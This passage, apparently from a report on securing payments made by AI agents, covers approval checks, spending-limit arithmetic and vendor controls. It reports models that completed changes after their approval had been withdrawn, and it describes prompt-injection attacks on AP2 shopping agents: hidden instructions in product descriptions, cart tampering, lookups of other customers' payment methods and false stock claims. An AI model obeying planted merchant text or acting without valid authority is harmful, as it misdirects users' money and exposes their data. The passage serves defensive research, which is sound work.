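A second study tested whether a model would notice the change without help. Five models worked through 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the service withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The table shows how often each model finished the task anyway, out of 36 runs unless stated otherwise.

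| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The Fable figures omit runs that Anthropic's API refused to process. A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but most models rarely used the status tool. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, using it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. When Santos-Grueiro put a commit-time check in front of the same services, no unauthorised change went through. This result was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule.

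Ordinary benchmarks can miss changes that an agent makes after losing permission. In three customer service tasks from a retail benchmark, four models made 12 such changes. The official scorer gave all 12 full marks because it checked only the final database.

#### The LangChain test

LangChain's approval feature pauses the agent until a person approves a tool call, then runs the call without checking again. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during the pause. LangChain carried out all 28 writes that had lost their authorisation, while the version with CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. The model had no turn between the change and the action, so better training could not have helped.

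The models usually continued the task after a refusal. In these runs, the four larger models read the current state after every refusal, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones. A payment agent could similarly fetch the corrected invoice and ask for a new approval.

#### The proofs and the delay

Santos-Grueiro also proved the main guarantees in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The central theorem is that, after any sequence of withdrawals, changes and attempted actions, every action in the log of completed actions had a valid approval when it happened. The log starts empty, and withdrawals and other changes add nothing to it. An attempted action adds an entry only if the execution point finds a complete, valid approval in the same step. Other proofs show that the chosen approval is always a single complete one and that a reservation works only once, for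 the exact action it names.

The proofs assume that every action goes through the execution point, that the check and the action happen as one indivisible step, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. They apply to a mathematical model, not to the Python programs in the tests, and they don't cover recovery after a crash. If a crash erased the record of used nonces, a bank could pay twice, so a payment system would need its own protection against that.

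CommitGate added little delay. Compared with a simpler checker, its first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer, and the whole process took less than a millisecond longer on average, out of a total of 47 to 57 milliseconds.

For payments, the harder problem is getting the execution point to enforce the approval. The ticket service in these tests could make a change conditional on an approval. A bank that accepts only an account number and an amount cannot do that, so the policy engine would have to make the final check just before it sends the transfer. That check would miss anything that changed while the bank processed the transfer.

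### When the price changes for a good reason

Exact matching also blocks some payments that both the shopper and the shop want. Suppose a shopper approves $100 for groceries in the evening. At four in the morning, the shop weighs the vegetables and the total comes to $103. The European Banking Federation raised this kind of case with the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, and argued that the shopper is no longer logged in and cannot conveniently approve again, so the shop would delay or cancel the order. Charging the extra $3 separately would add fees and put a confusing second entry on the statement.

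Under the EBA's answer, if the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must match what the shopper approved. If it is unknown and the shopper pays by card, the bank may accept any final amount up to the approved one. For anything higher, the bank must authenticate the shopper again or decline. The shop can therefore ask for $110 at the start in case the vegetables weigh more than expected.

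Industry groups wanted more flexibility. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, pointed out that delivery charges and currency conversion also change the final amount. According to The Payments Association's *Let's talk about Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed in 2021 letting the price rise by 20% without a new approval.

A general tolerance is riskier when an agent makes the purchases. With a 20% margin, a compromised agent could send the landlord $1,440 instead of $1,200, and a dishonest shop could add 20% to every order. A ceiling chosen by the buyer limits the loss on each purchase to an amount the buyer has seen. The buyer can tighten that limit by approving the parts separately, with fixed prices for the goods, tax at the published rate and at most $8 for delivery. The shop could then not use the delivery allowance to substitute a more expensive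 item. The rent could follow the model of Article 85a, with an agreement that allows one increase a year by a stated formula.

Asking the buyer to approve again whenever the total changes is safer in theory, but frequent requests encourage the careless approvals that Anthropic saw in its testers.

Tying an approval to too many facts also causes unnecessary refusals. In the LangChain tests, approvals covered the whole ticket, so a change to a field unrelated to the task blocked three or four legitimate writes per model. In another test, 16 workers tried to change the same record at once. The first change altered the version number, which invalidated the other 15 requests. That is the right result when all 16 are trying to pay the same invoice. But if every payment depended on one version number for the company's account, a payment to one supplier would needlessly invalidate pending payments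 to others.

The remedy is to tie each approval only to the facts that affect it. In a test with nine harmless changes elsewhere in the system, all the approvals tied to relevant facts stayed valid, while all those tied to a system-wide counter became invalid. For an invoice, the relevant facts would include the account number, amount, currency and goods, but probably not the supplier's phone number.

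### Facts that nobody listed

Leaving out a fact that matters is more dangerous than including one that doesn't, because the check will never cover the missing fact. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar commit-time design on a set of attacks written by other researchers. The design allowed all 700 legitimate actions and handled every kind of change it was built to represent, but it let through invalid actions in 25% of the full attack set because those attacks broke rules it did not cover.

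Exact matching also gives no protection when the approval is wrong. If the tenant believes the fraudster's email and approves the new account number, the approval is live, the details match and the bank sends $1,200 to the fraudster. Checking the payee's name against the account holder's might warn the tenant before they approve the payment. The Paypers reports that banks in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025.

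A policy can easily leave out a fact it needs. Suppose the tenant pays January's rent by hand in the bank's own app. The policy engine's records still list the rent as unpaid, and every condition about the approval holds, so the agent pays a second time. To prevent this, the policy has to require that nobody has paid the rent yet, and the engine has to check this against the bank's list of transactions instead of its own.

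## Limits on time, number and amount

A policy that doesn't account for one fact, such as a rent payment the tenant has already made by hand, can let the same mistake through repeatedly. Limits on time, number and amount cap how much money these mistakes can take from the account. The damage bound is the most money a fully compromised agent can misdirect before its authority ends, given that the other defences have already failed, for example because the fraudster's account number is on the allowlist.

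### Four meanings of "short-lived"

Vendors and security engineers often call an agent's access short-lived, but the phrase can refer to four different periods.

| Period | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential's life | How long a key, token or card number works | A token that an agent reuses for each purchase |
| Approval's freshness | How old an approval can be when the bank acts on it | At most 11 seconds for the builder's invoice |
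| Budget session | How long spending counts towards one total | AgentCore's example of $100 over 60 minutes |
| Authorisation window | How long money can move under a grant | The time between the start and end of an x402 payment's validity |

A long-lived credential can be fairly safe. In the system Visa describes for agents, a customer enrols a card once and the developer reuses the same token identifier for later purchases. Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* explains that the agent also needs an instruction with a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. If Visa releases no money without a current instruction, a thief can do little with the enrolment alone.

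A short-lived credential can authorize a payment that stays valid long after the credential expires. For example, an agent might use a wallet credential that expires after ten minutes to sign an x402 payment that is valid for 30 days. The coffee permit had a similar fault, because its allowance lasted past its deadline.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a security design from the internet company Cloudflare, recommends credentials that expire with the task, often within minutes, so that a thief can't use an old one found in a log. Payment authorisations must also be short-lived, and even then they need a limit on the amount that can be spent.

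### The damage bound

Let *c* be the most that one payment can move, *n* the largest number of payments and *K* the cap on their total. Since *n* payments of at most *c* can't add up to more than *nc*, and the total can't exceed *K*,

damage bound = min(*K*, *nc*).

An attacker can reach this figure by making payments of *c* until one of the limits runs out, with a smaller last payment if necessary. These three limits therefore can't guarantee a lower figure unless the account holds less.

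The tenant's policy has *c* = $1,500 and *K* = $2,000, with no limit on the number of payments, so the damage bound for a month is $2,000. Adding a limit of three payments, one for each payee, would not change the bound, because *nc* would be $4,500. A limit of one payment would reduce the bound to $1,500, but the agent could no longer pay the utility bills.

A limit on the amount of each payment does not limit the total. Highnote, a company that helps businesses issue cards, gives the example of a $100 per-transaction limit. On its own, that rule would allow a hundred payments of $100. Highnote has a separate rule for the number of authorisations, and setting it to five would limit the loss to $500. Highnote also suggests setting a $500 limit at $505 or $510 to allow for cash machine fees. If the card allows ten payments, an extra $10 on each raises the maximum loss by $100.

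If a time limit is the only restriction, the account's balance is the only effective cap on losses, because software can pay so quickly. For example, an agent that can make ten payments a second of up to $1,500 each could move $9 million in ten minutes. Cutting the window to one minute would still allow $900,000. Silverlock warns that rate limits designed for people may react too slowly to agents.

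A time limit becomes useful when another rule limits how often the agent can pay. If payments must be at least 30 minutes apart, an agent can make at most 21 in ten hours, one at the start and one after each half hour. With *c* = $1,500 per payment, damage is limited to $31,500. For the tenant, the $2,000 limit on total payments is still far better.

### Midnight at the end of the month

The tenant's total resets to zero each month, so a fraudster can take two months' limits in quick succession. Suppose the tenant paid January's bills by hand, so the agent has spent nothing, and a fraudster gets a false account onto the allowlist late on 31 January. At 11:50 p.m. the agent pays the fraudster $1,500 and then $500. It makes the same two payments shortly after midnight. Every payment is within the policy, but the fraudster has received $4,000 in less than half an hour from an account with a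 $2,000 monthly limit.

In general, an attack that lasts *T* days can touch one more budget period than its length suggests. If each period lasts *P* days, the bound is

(⌈*T*/*P*⌉ + 1) × *K*,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A daily cap of $200 therefore allows up to $800 in an attack that lasts 72 hours, because 72 hours starting at noon touch four calendar days.

A rolling limit closes the gap by adding up the payments in the last 30 days instead of the current month. After the fraudster took $2,000 before midnight, the policy engine would deny the rest. But it might also deny the rent, because 1 February and 1 March are 28 days apart in most years. A 30-day total would then include two payments of $1,200 and exceed $2,000. A rolling period of 27 days avoids this. If the tenant paid February's rent late, March's payment could still exceed the limit and need separate approval.

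### Fewer approvals or less exposure

A grant for a single payment has the smallest damage bound, but someone has to approve every grant. Suppose an agent makes *m* payments a month of size *p*, spread evenly, and each grant covers *w* of them. The user gives *m*/*w* approvals a month, and a compromised agent can misdirect *wp* under each grant. Multiplying the two gives

(*m*/*w*) × *wp* = *mp*.

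The product is always the month's total spending, so halving the exposure doubles the number of approvals. With 60 payments of $50, the total is $3,000 and the choices look like this:

| Payments per grant | Approvals a month | Exposure per grant | Length of a grant in a 30-day month |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60 | $50 | Half a day |
| 5 | 12 | $250 | 2.5 days |
| 10 | 6 | $500 | 5 days |
| 20 | 3 | $1,000 | 10 days |
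| 60 | 1 | $3,000 | 30 days |

An attack that begins partway through a grant can take only the money not yet spent. If the attack is equally likely to begin before each of ten payments, the average amount left is $275, but the worst case is still $500.

The table shows the loss from one grant. If nobody notices the attack and the user keeps approving new grants, the attacker can take $3,000 over the month whichever row the user picked. Shorter grants help because each approval gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

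Uneven payments make the trade-off worse. If one of the 60 payments is $400 and the user doesn't know when it will come, every ten-payment grant needs a cap of $850 instead of $500. If the user approves the large payment separately, each grant's cap can stay at $500.

A user who knows every payee and amount in advance does not need to accept this trade-off. One approval can list all 60 exact payments, and a compromised agent cannot redirect any of them. The trade-off matters for spending that the user can describe only in general terms, such as supplies an agent will buy during the month.

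### Automatic renewal

If a developer lets grants renew themselves to avoid the trade-off, an attacker effectively has one continuous window. For example, a $250 grant that lasts one hour and renews whenever it expires would give the agent 48 grants, worth $12,000 in total, over a 48-hour weekend.

Renewal limits the damage only if it requires fresh evidence from a source that the attacker does not control. A message from the agent that the task is unfinished does not qualify, and neither does a successful login, because a compromised agent can still log in. Better evidence would be

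- a list of transactions from the bank, showing that the last payments went to the expected payees;
- a new invoice with the supplier's signature; or
- the user's approval on a separate device.

Renewing a credential is safer than renewing a budget. In Silverlock's design, software checks each renewal against the task's original permissions. Renewal cannot restore a removed permission or extend the task's maximum lifetime, and broader authority requires a new task. An agent could use a dozen ten-minute credentials in a row without raising its spending limit, provided that the running total of its spending carries over.

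*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on batches of payments, warns that signing a credential again must not replenish its allowance. The execution point can keep one record across all the credentials for a batch, or start a new record only when the old credentials can no longer move money. Otherwise, if a $250 grant renews ten minutes early and the old one stays valid, the agent can spend up to $500 during the overlap.

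Some payment systems also let an agent's software change an existing grant. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* describes an interface to Visa's system for agent purchases that lets an agent update a purchase intent after the customer's request changes. Visa's update request includes the intent's end time. This limit protects the customer from a compromised agent only if extending it requires fresh approval, such as another use of the customer's passkey.

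### Revocation delay and slow settlement

A user who notices an attack can revoke the agent's authority before it expires, but payments continue until the revocation reaches the execution point. If the user notices after *d* minutes and the revocation takes another *r* minutes, the attacker has *d* + *r* minutes or the time left before the authority expires, whichever is shorter. An attacker diverting $50 a minute would take $1,250 if the user noticed after 20 minutes and the revocation took five.

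Users may also forget to revoke authority they no longer want the agent to have. Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of Chargebacks911, a financial technology company, warns in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that permissions may stay valid long after the user's intentions have changed. Kossmann recommends a way to revoke authority immediately, as well as expiry conditions, which can end it even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

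Revocation may not reach a payment that is already under way. Zheng and colleagues collected examples from ordinary business payments:

- When a customer of CheckIssuing, a cheque-mailing service, cancels a cheque that is already in the post, the recipient can still deposit it unless the bank places a separate stop on it.
- The City University of New York paid $544 twice because someone cashed the original cheque before the university placed a stop on it.
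- Plaid, which provides bank transfers to other companies, lets customers cancel a transfer only until Plaid submits it to ACH, the US network for bank transfers.

Taking away an agent's access to a wallet prevents new signatures, but a basic x402 authorisation the agent has already obtained can remain valid until its signed end time. The user has to assume that every outstanding authorisation may still be used to take money from the wallet.

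Slow settlement can also defeat a spending cap. Suppose a transfer takes two days to settle and the policy engine counts only settled transfers towards the tenant's $2,000 limit. The agent could keep submitting transfers for two days while the recorded total stayed at zero. As with AgentCore's session budget, the engine should deduct each payment before it goes out and restore the amount only after a confirmed failure. A slow bank may then inconveniently tie up part of the budget for days, but spending stays within the limit.

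If the policy engine holds every payment above $500 for a day, the user can cancel a fraudulent one before the bank receives it. The delay doesn't suit a shopper at a checkout, but rent and supplier invoices can usually wait.

### ActWithin

Some payments can't wait until the execution point learns of a correction. Zheng and colleagues calculated how much a compromised agent could misdirect before then, and designed a limit called ActWithin that minimizes the loss.

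One example is a batch of four payouts, one of 12 units and three of 4 units each. The payer approves two possible payees for each payout in advance, the original and one alternative, but allows at most one payout to go to its alternative. The business later decides which payout to change, if any, but the payments fall due before the execution point can verify that decision.

Let *A*₁ to *A*₄ be the original payments and *B*₁ to *B*₄ their replacements. Suppose the business redirects the 12-unit payout, so the correct payments are *B*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄. The compromised agent has a valid single-use permission for each of the eight payments. The execution point allows at most four payments and 24 units in total, so the damage can extend to the entire batch but no further.

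An extra limit on the replacements might reduce the loss. The next table compares two such limits.

| Limit on replacements | Wrong payments the agent can make | Wrong units |
|---|---|---:|
| At most 12 units | *A*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃, *B*₄ | 12 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 24 |
| At most one payment | *A*₁, *B*₂ | 12 + 4 = 16 |

The amount cap must be at least 12 units, because the business may need to redirect the largest payout. But a 12-unit cap also allows three wrong replacements of 4 units each. ActWithin limits the number of replacements, which blocks two of those three.

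#### Why 16 is the minimum

Suppose the business had redirected the second payout instead of the first. The correct payments would be *A*₁, *B*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄, and any acceptable rule would have to allow them. If the business redirected the first payout, a compromised agent can still submit the same four payments at the same times. The execution point has the same information in both cases, so it must allow them again. *A*₁ and *B*₂ would then be wrong, and they total 16 units.

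Any rule that always completes every approved plan must therefore allow a loss of at least 16. Random decisions don't lower this minimum, because a rule that sometimes refused these payments would sometimes refuse a legitimate batch.

The other half of the proof shows that the quota never allows more. Let *q* be the number of replacements the payer permits. An original can be wrong only where the business chose a replacement, so at most *q* originals can be wrong. The quota also allows at most *q* wrong replacements, which must be for other payouts. If each replacement has the same amount as its original, the worst possible loss is the sum of the 2*q* largest payouts, or of the whole batch if it has fewer than 2*q*. In the example, that is 12 + 4 = 16.

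An amount cap can do worse because several small payments may fit into the space left for a large one. Let *H* be the sum of the *q* largest payouts, *N* the sum of the next *q* largest, and *F* the largest sum that any of the remaining payouts can make without exceeding *H*. With equal amounts for originals and replacements,

loss under the quota = *H* + *N*, and

loss under the amount cap = *H* + *F*.

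Here *H* = 12, *N* = 4 and *F* = 12. The two limits give the same result if all the payouts are the same size or the payer lets at least half of them change.

#### How much the quota saves

In the example, the quota reduces the worst loss by a third. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is the largest reduction possible when a quarter of the payouts can change, so most batches will benefit less. They calculated the reductions for two sets of payment amounts: 356,613 simulated transactions from IBM's AMLSim, a tool for research on money laundering, and 1,980 payments from a catalogue of test scenarios.

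| Batches | Payouts that may change | Reduction in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---:|
| AMLSim, 16 to 64 payouts | A quarter | 16.23–16.88% |
| Test catalogue, 16 to 64 payouts | A quarter | 10.12–12.52% |
| AMLSim, 32 payouts | One | 2.62% |
| AMLSim, 64 payouts | One | 1.32% |
| Test catalogue in its original sequences, 2 to 8 payouts | One | 2.69% |

The higher figures come from batches that the researchers assembled. The 2.69% figure comes from 760 sequences that kept their original payees, amounts and available funds, although the researchers had to invent the alternative payees. The quota lowered the worst-case loss in 286 of those sequences and made no difference in the other 474.

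Zheng and colleagues also disclose that they widened the range of batch sizes and quotas after earlier tests showed small gains. A company that expects one correction in a typical batch should therefore expect a saving closer to 3% than to 16%. All these figures are calculated worst cases and don't measure how often attacks happen.

The researchers also ran both limits on a local copy of MetaMask's software for delegating wallet permissions. In tests with eight payments and up to two replacements, both limits allowed all 37 approved plans. The quota reduced the worst loss by 13.74%, from 93,962 to 81,056 units of test currency.

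#### When the result applies

The proof requires one trusted execution point that checks every payment and updates the count in the same indivisible step. The payer must list all the alternatives in advance, and the batch must start with an unused quota. An attacker can still use the only replacement on the wrong payout, which blocks the genuine correction.

A company that can verify its decision before the deadline should do that instead, because verification reduces the worst loss to zero. Delaying only some payouts can also help more than the quota. If the 12-unit payout can wait for verification but the three smaller ones can't, the agent can misdirect at most two payouts of 4 units under the quota, so the worst loss falls from 16 units to 8.

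Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could configure the same quota by hand, but they prove that no more elaborate rule would do better with the same information. AP2 already supports budgets and a maximum number of repeated payments, but a quota on replacements would need extra software to identify which payments belong to the same batch. The researchers haven't built or tested that version.

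### Limits in cards, tokens and shops

Companies that sell payment tools for agents offer different combinations of these limits.

| Product | Amount | Number | Time | Payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe shared payment token | Maximum total | No count listed | Expiry time | One seller |
| Visa purchase intent | Threshold required | Frequency optional | End time required | Merchant name optional |
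| Rain scoped card | Fixed when issued | One purchase for a single-use card | Expiry fixed when issued | One merchant |
| Wirex Navoka card | Spending limits and daily cap | No count listed | User can freeze the card | Allowed merchants and countries |
| Sunrate Agentic Card | Limit on spending | One transaction or workflow | Validity period | Merchant category |
| Walmart Agent Profile | Customer's spending limit | Approval for each purchase optional | Customer can delete the profile | Walmart |

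#### Stripe's tokens

A Stripe token lets a seller charge a customer's payment method without seeing the card number. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a maximum of $10 and expires 24 hours after its creation. Stripe deactivates a token once it reaches its maximum, which caps the loss even with no limit on the number of payments. Lago, which makes billing software, can charge successive invoices to one token. When the token expires or reaches its limit, Stripe rejects the next payment and the business has to attach a new token.

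The limits are only as trustworthy as whoever sets them. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent, whose Stripe account holds the payment method, creates the token and sets the seller, maximum amount and expiry time. These limits protect the customer from a seller who tries to overcharge, but an attacker who controls the software that creates tokens can name another seller, raise the amount or create a second token when the first runs out. Limiting that attacker requires a separate policy engine that decides which tokens the software may create.

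#### Visa's purchase intents

According to Bank of America's documentation, Visa's purchase intents require an amount threshold and an end time, but the merchant's name and the payment frequency are optional. The sample request has a threshold of $10,000, a weekly frequency and an empty merchant name, although its text prompt mentions Best Buy. A developer who copied this sample would need to know whether the threshold applies to each payment, which would allow $100,000 over ten weeks, or to all of them together, which would allow $10,000. The developer should also fill in the merchant's name, because a prompt written for people may not restrict the payee.

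For purchases through ChatGPT, Visa plans spending limits, required approvals and approved merchants, as Fortune (2026) reported.

#### Virtual cards

Rain's virtual cards come closest to permission for one exact payment. The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments* explains that Rain fixes the amount, merchant and expiry when it issues a card for a task, and checks them when the merchant requests payment. A single-use card stops working after one approved purchase. The agent can spend only what its owner has already put into a vault.

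Rain's example shows why limits on each card are not enough. A bakery owner puts $5,000 into a vault, restricts the agent to suppliers and requires approval for anything above $1,500. The agent pays suppliers $640 and $800 without approval, but Rain holds a $2,400 equipment purchase until the owner approves it. If a compromised agent could request as many cards as it liked, it could spend the full $5,000 on suppliers without approval, in three payments of $1,500 and one of $500. The most the owner can lose is therefore the vault's balance, which the owner could keep lower by adding money weekly instead of monthly.

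Wirex also gives each agent its own account, with a card, a daily cap and a list of allowed merchants that the agent cannot change, according to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*. Money moves instantly between this account and the user's personal ones. The separate balance limits the loss only if a compromised agent can't top it up. Otherwise, the limit on losses depends on the daily cap, which an attacker can spend twice in quick succession, just before and just after midnight.

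The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* reports that Sunrate's business cards can expire automatically when a task ends. If the agent itself reports the end of the task, a compromised agent can fail to report it, so the card's fixed validity period is the more dependable limit. Sunrate also lets agents create payment cards, so a company needs a limit on the cards' combined spending as well as on each card.

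#### Walmart's Agent Profiles

Walmart announced its controls for shopping agents in October 2026, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*. Customers give each agent a separate profile in their Walmart account. They can approve every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

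Meta's shopping agent, Muse, gained access to Walmart in November through the retailer's Agent Gateway, a still invitation-only test for connecting outside agents. etailment's *Walmart* (2026) reports that Muse can complete purchases within the customer's limits without further approval, although Walmart can still ask for approval. Muse cannot add or change payment methods. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) explains that the customer can see which purchases the agent made, and Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reports that the customer can disable its access at any time.

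How well a $200 limit protects the customer depends on what it covers. If it covers everything the agent buys until the customer sets a new limit, the most the customer can lose is $200. If it applies to each order, ten orders could cost $2,000, and if it resets every day, an attack around midnight could cost $400. For agents that shop outside the gateway, Walmart requires a person to approve every purchase. This is the safest setting for the customer's money, but it requires the most approvals.

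## Payments that pass every check but were not wanted

A $200 cap on an agent's spending limits the customer's loss, but the agent can still spend the $200 badly. It might choose a more expensive product than the customer needed, add an accessory that nobody asked for, or pay a bill that the customer has already paid. Each of these payments can still go to a payee on the allowlist, stay within every limit and carry valid signatures.

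Let *E* be the set of payments that the policy allows and *W* the set that the user would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The remaining harm comes from payments in

*E* ∖ *W*,

which means everything in *E* that is not in *W*. Stricter rules make *E* smaller, but no software can work out *W* exactly, because it depends on preferences that the user never wrote down. A duplicate bill is the easiest case, since the bank's records show the earlier payment. A poor choice of product leaves no such record.

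Suppose a shopper asks an agent for running shoes and sets a limit of $100. A shop lists a suitable pair at $60 and a similar pair at $95. The shop's text convinces the agent that the cheaper pair is no longer available, so the agent buys the $95 pair. The signatures prove that the shop offered this pair for $95 and that an authorised agent accepted. The spending check confirms that $95 is within the limit. The payment passes both checks because neither takes the $60 pair into account.

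Steering of this kind can cost the shopper up to *K* − *m* per purchase ($40 here), where *K* is the limit and *m* is the price of the cheapest suitable product. A limit of $65 would reduce that to $5, but to set it, the shopper would need to know what the shoes cost before the agent searches.

### Attacks through product descriptions

The first published attacks of this kind on AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, appear in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). Debi, Zhu and Gupta built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the request. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. With only one task and ten trials per condition,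 the study shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study on Google's published sample code for AP2 v0.2. They assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant who controls the text it sends the agent, the order of its listings and the contents of any cart it signs. They tested three attacks:

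- **Lookup attack.** The merchant's text gets the agent to request another customer's payment methods. The agent receives a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not the full card number.
- **Cart attack.** The text gets the agent to add an item, change a price or redirect the payment. The resulting cart has valid signatures but doesn't match what the shop displayed.
- **Selection attack.** A false claim about stock, or about which product replaced which, leads the agent to recommend the more expensive of two genuine products.

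| Attack | Model | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Selection | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

Google's sample agents specify Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default. The selection attack succeeded against that model 23.3% of the time, and more often against its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

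These rates are for an attacker who has had time to practise. Louck and colleagues reworded the lookup and cart attacks over three rounds. The lookup attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and the cart attack's rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. For the selection attack, they scored the agent's recommendation rather than a completed payment, so a shopper could still have refused the purchase.

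### Why false facts work on models that reject instructions

The selection attack contains no instruction for a model to reject. A shopping agent has to rely on some of what a shop tells it about stock and prices, and when that information is false, the agent can reason sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Louck and colleagues tried the selection attack on 17 Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the model. More capable models were not safer, as the attack succeeded 61.9% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1% on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the false claim in 41.1% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 usually declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third option.

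That result suggests that developers can train models to verify such claims. The tests did not include Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in Google DeepMind's attack study, so they may overstate the risk with the newest models. However, the owner of a payment protocol cannot rely on companies using a robust model, because the owner does not choose which model each company uses.

In a related test with 27 models, attacks using false facts succeeded in 71.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed a planted instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on a false fact in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

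The problem also occurs outside AP2. The false claim changed the choice in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents, a separate agent framework, and in 29 of 30 on the CoralOS marketplace. Without the claim, neither system chose the expensive product in any of 30 trials.

Google's consumer assistant was also vulnerable. It rejected the false claim in all eight trials where the researchers pasted it into the chat, but when it fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. The premium version did so in 11 of 13 trials, and correctly identified the text as an attack in one of its refusals.

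### The missing protections in AP2

According to AP2's security guidance, planted text may lead an agent to make poor purchases, but the limits in a mandate will still bound the damage. Louck and colleagues found two reasons why the limits may not do so.

First, someone has to fill in the limits. Google's sample code includes one agent for purchases made while the user is present and another for purchases made while the user is absent. The agent for absent users sets a list of allowed payees and a range of amounts, but the other creates its mandates with no limits. AP2's software kit fails open in that case, because it treats an empty list of limits as one that nothing can violate and passes the check.

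To see what the missing limits would have achieved, the researchers applied them to successful attacks from their tests on 27 models:

| Effect of the attack | Cases | Result with the limits filled in |
|---|---:|---|
| Payment redirected to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A limit at the requested price rejected all of them |
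| Extra item added with no change in the total | 597 | The amount limit accepted all of them |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight limit rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

The other reason is that the agent asks the credential provider for a customer's payment methods before it has assembled a cart. No mandate exists yet, so there are no limits to check the request against, and the agent can supply any email address.

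The researchers reported the lookup attack to Google's bug programme. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it. The attack still worked on the current sample code when the researchers wrote the paper.

### A-VIP

Louck and colleagues also designed a defence called A-VIP. Its main checks ignore the wording of the merchant's text and compare each step of the purchase with records of what the user requested and what the shop displayed.

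#### Payment methods

To stop the lookup attack, A-VIP prevents the agent from choosing the customer. When the agent requests a payment token, it supplies only its session number. The credential provider identifies the customer who logged in to that session and returns a single-use token tied to the session, the cart, the merchant and an expiry time. The agent never handles the customer's account identifier, so planted text cannot make it substitute a victim's identifier.

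A simpler access check at the credential provider would also stop the agent from looking up another customer. The token further ensures that no other merchant can redeem it and nobody can use it for a different cart. The researchers confirmed these properties with a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a formal model.

#### Carts

To stop the cart attack, the shopping agent's software saves a snapshot of each product and price when the shop displays it. Suppose the cart has *n* lines, and line *i* contains a quantity *q*ᵢ of a product at unit price *u*ᵢ. A-VIP accepts the cart only if

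- every product and price matches the snapshot;
- no quantity exceeds what the user asked for;
- the currency is one that the shop displayed;
- the total equals *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*u*ₙ; and
- the money goes to the merchant that displayed the products.

Tax, delivery and discounts can appear as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the user authorised them. Other checks reject reused mandates, overlong validity periods and a second cart under one approval.

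In the tests, these rules caught all seven kinds of cart tampering without rejecting any legitimate cart. An attacker cannot get around them by rewording the product description, because they compare identities and numbers. But they depend on an accurate snapshot of the listing, and Louck and colleagues assume that the shopping agent's software can be trusted. An attacker who controlled the harness could save a false snapshot, so a stronger design would record the listing somewhere the harness cannot edit.

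#### Choices

The $95 shoes pass all of these checks because the shop displayed them at $95. All 68 carts tested from successful selection attacks also passed. Nothing in these carts is false, so A-VIP has no grounds for blocking them and can only ask the user to decide.

The rule requires the shopper to confirm a purchase when the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. In the shoe example, the shopper would have to confirm the $95 pair if they had set no budget. The rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also flagged all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no stated budget. It required no confirmation for eight similar requests that did include a budget.

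A budget limits the loss from a selection attack but can also hide the attack from the user. Under Louck and colleagues' rule, the shopper's $100 budget counts as approval for anything up to $100, so the agent could buy the $95 pair without asking. Their conclusion that a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection therefore seems too generous.

The rule also misses a useless product that is the cheapest on offer, and an unwanted accessory that the shop bundles into a single item.

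### The threat model for AP2

Product descriptions are only one way to influence a purchase before anyone signs it. Aviv and colleagues examined the whole of AP2 v0.2 and listed 48 threats:

| What the attacker corrupts | Threats |
|---|---:|
| The meaning of a mandate | 10 |
| The identity of whoever signed or approved it | 9 |
| Software, tools or services that the system trusts | 13 |
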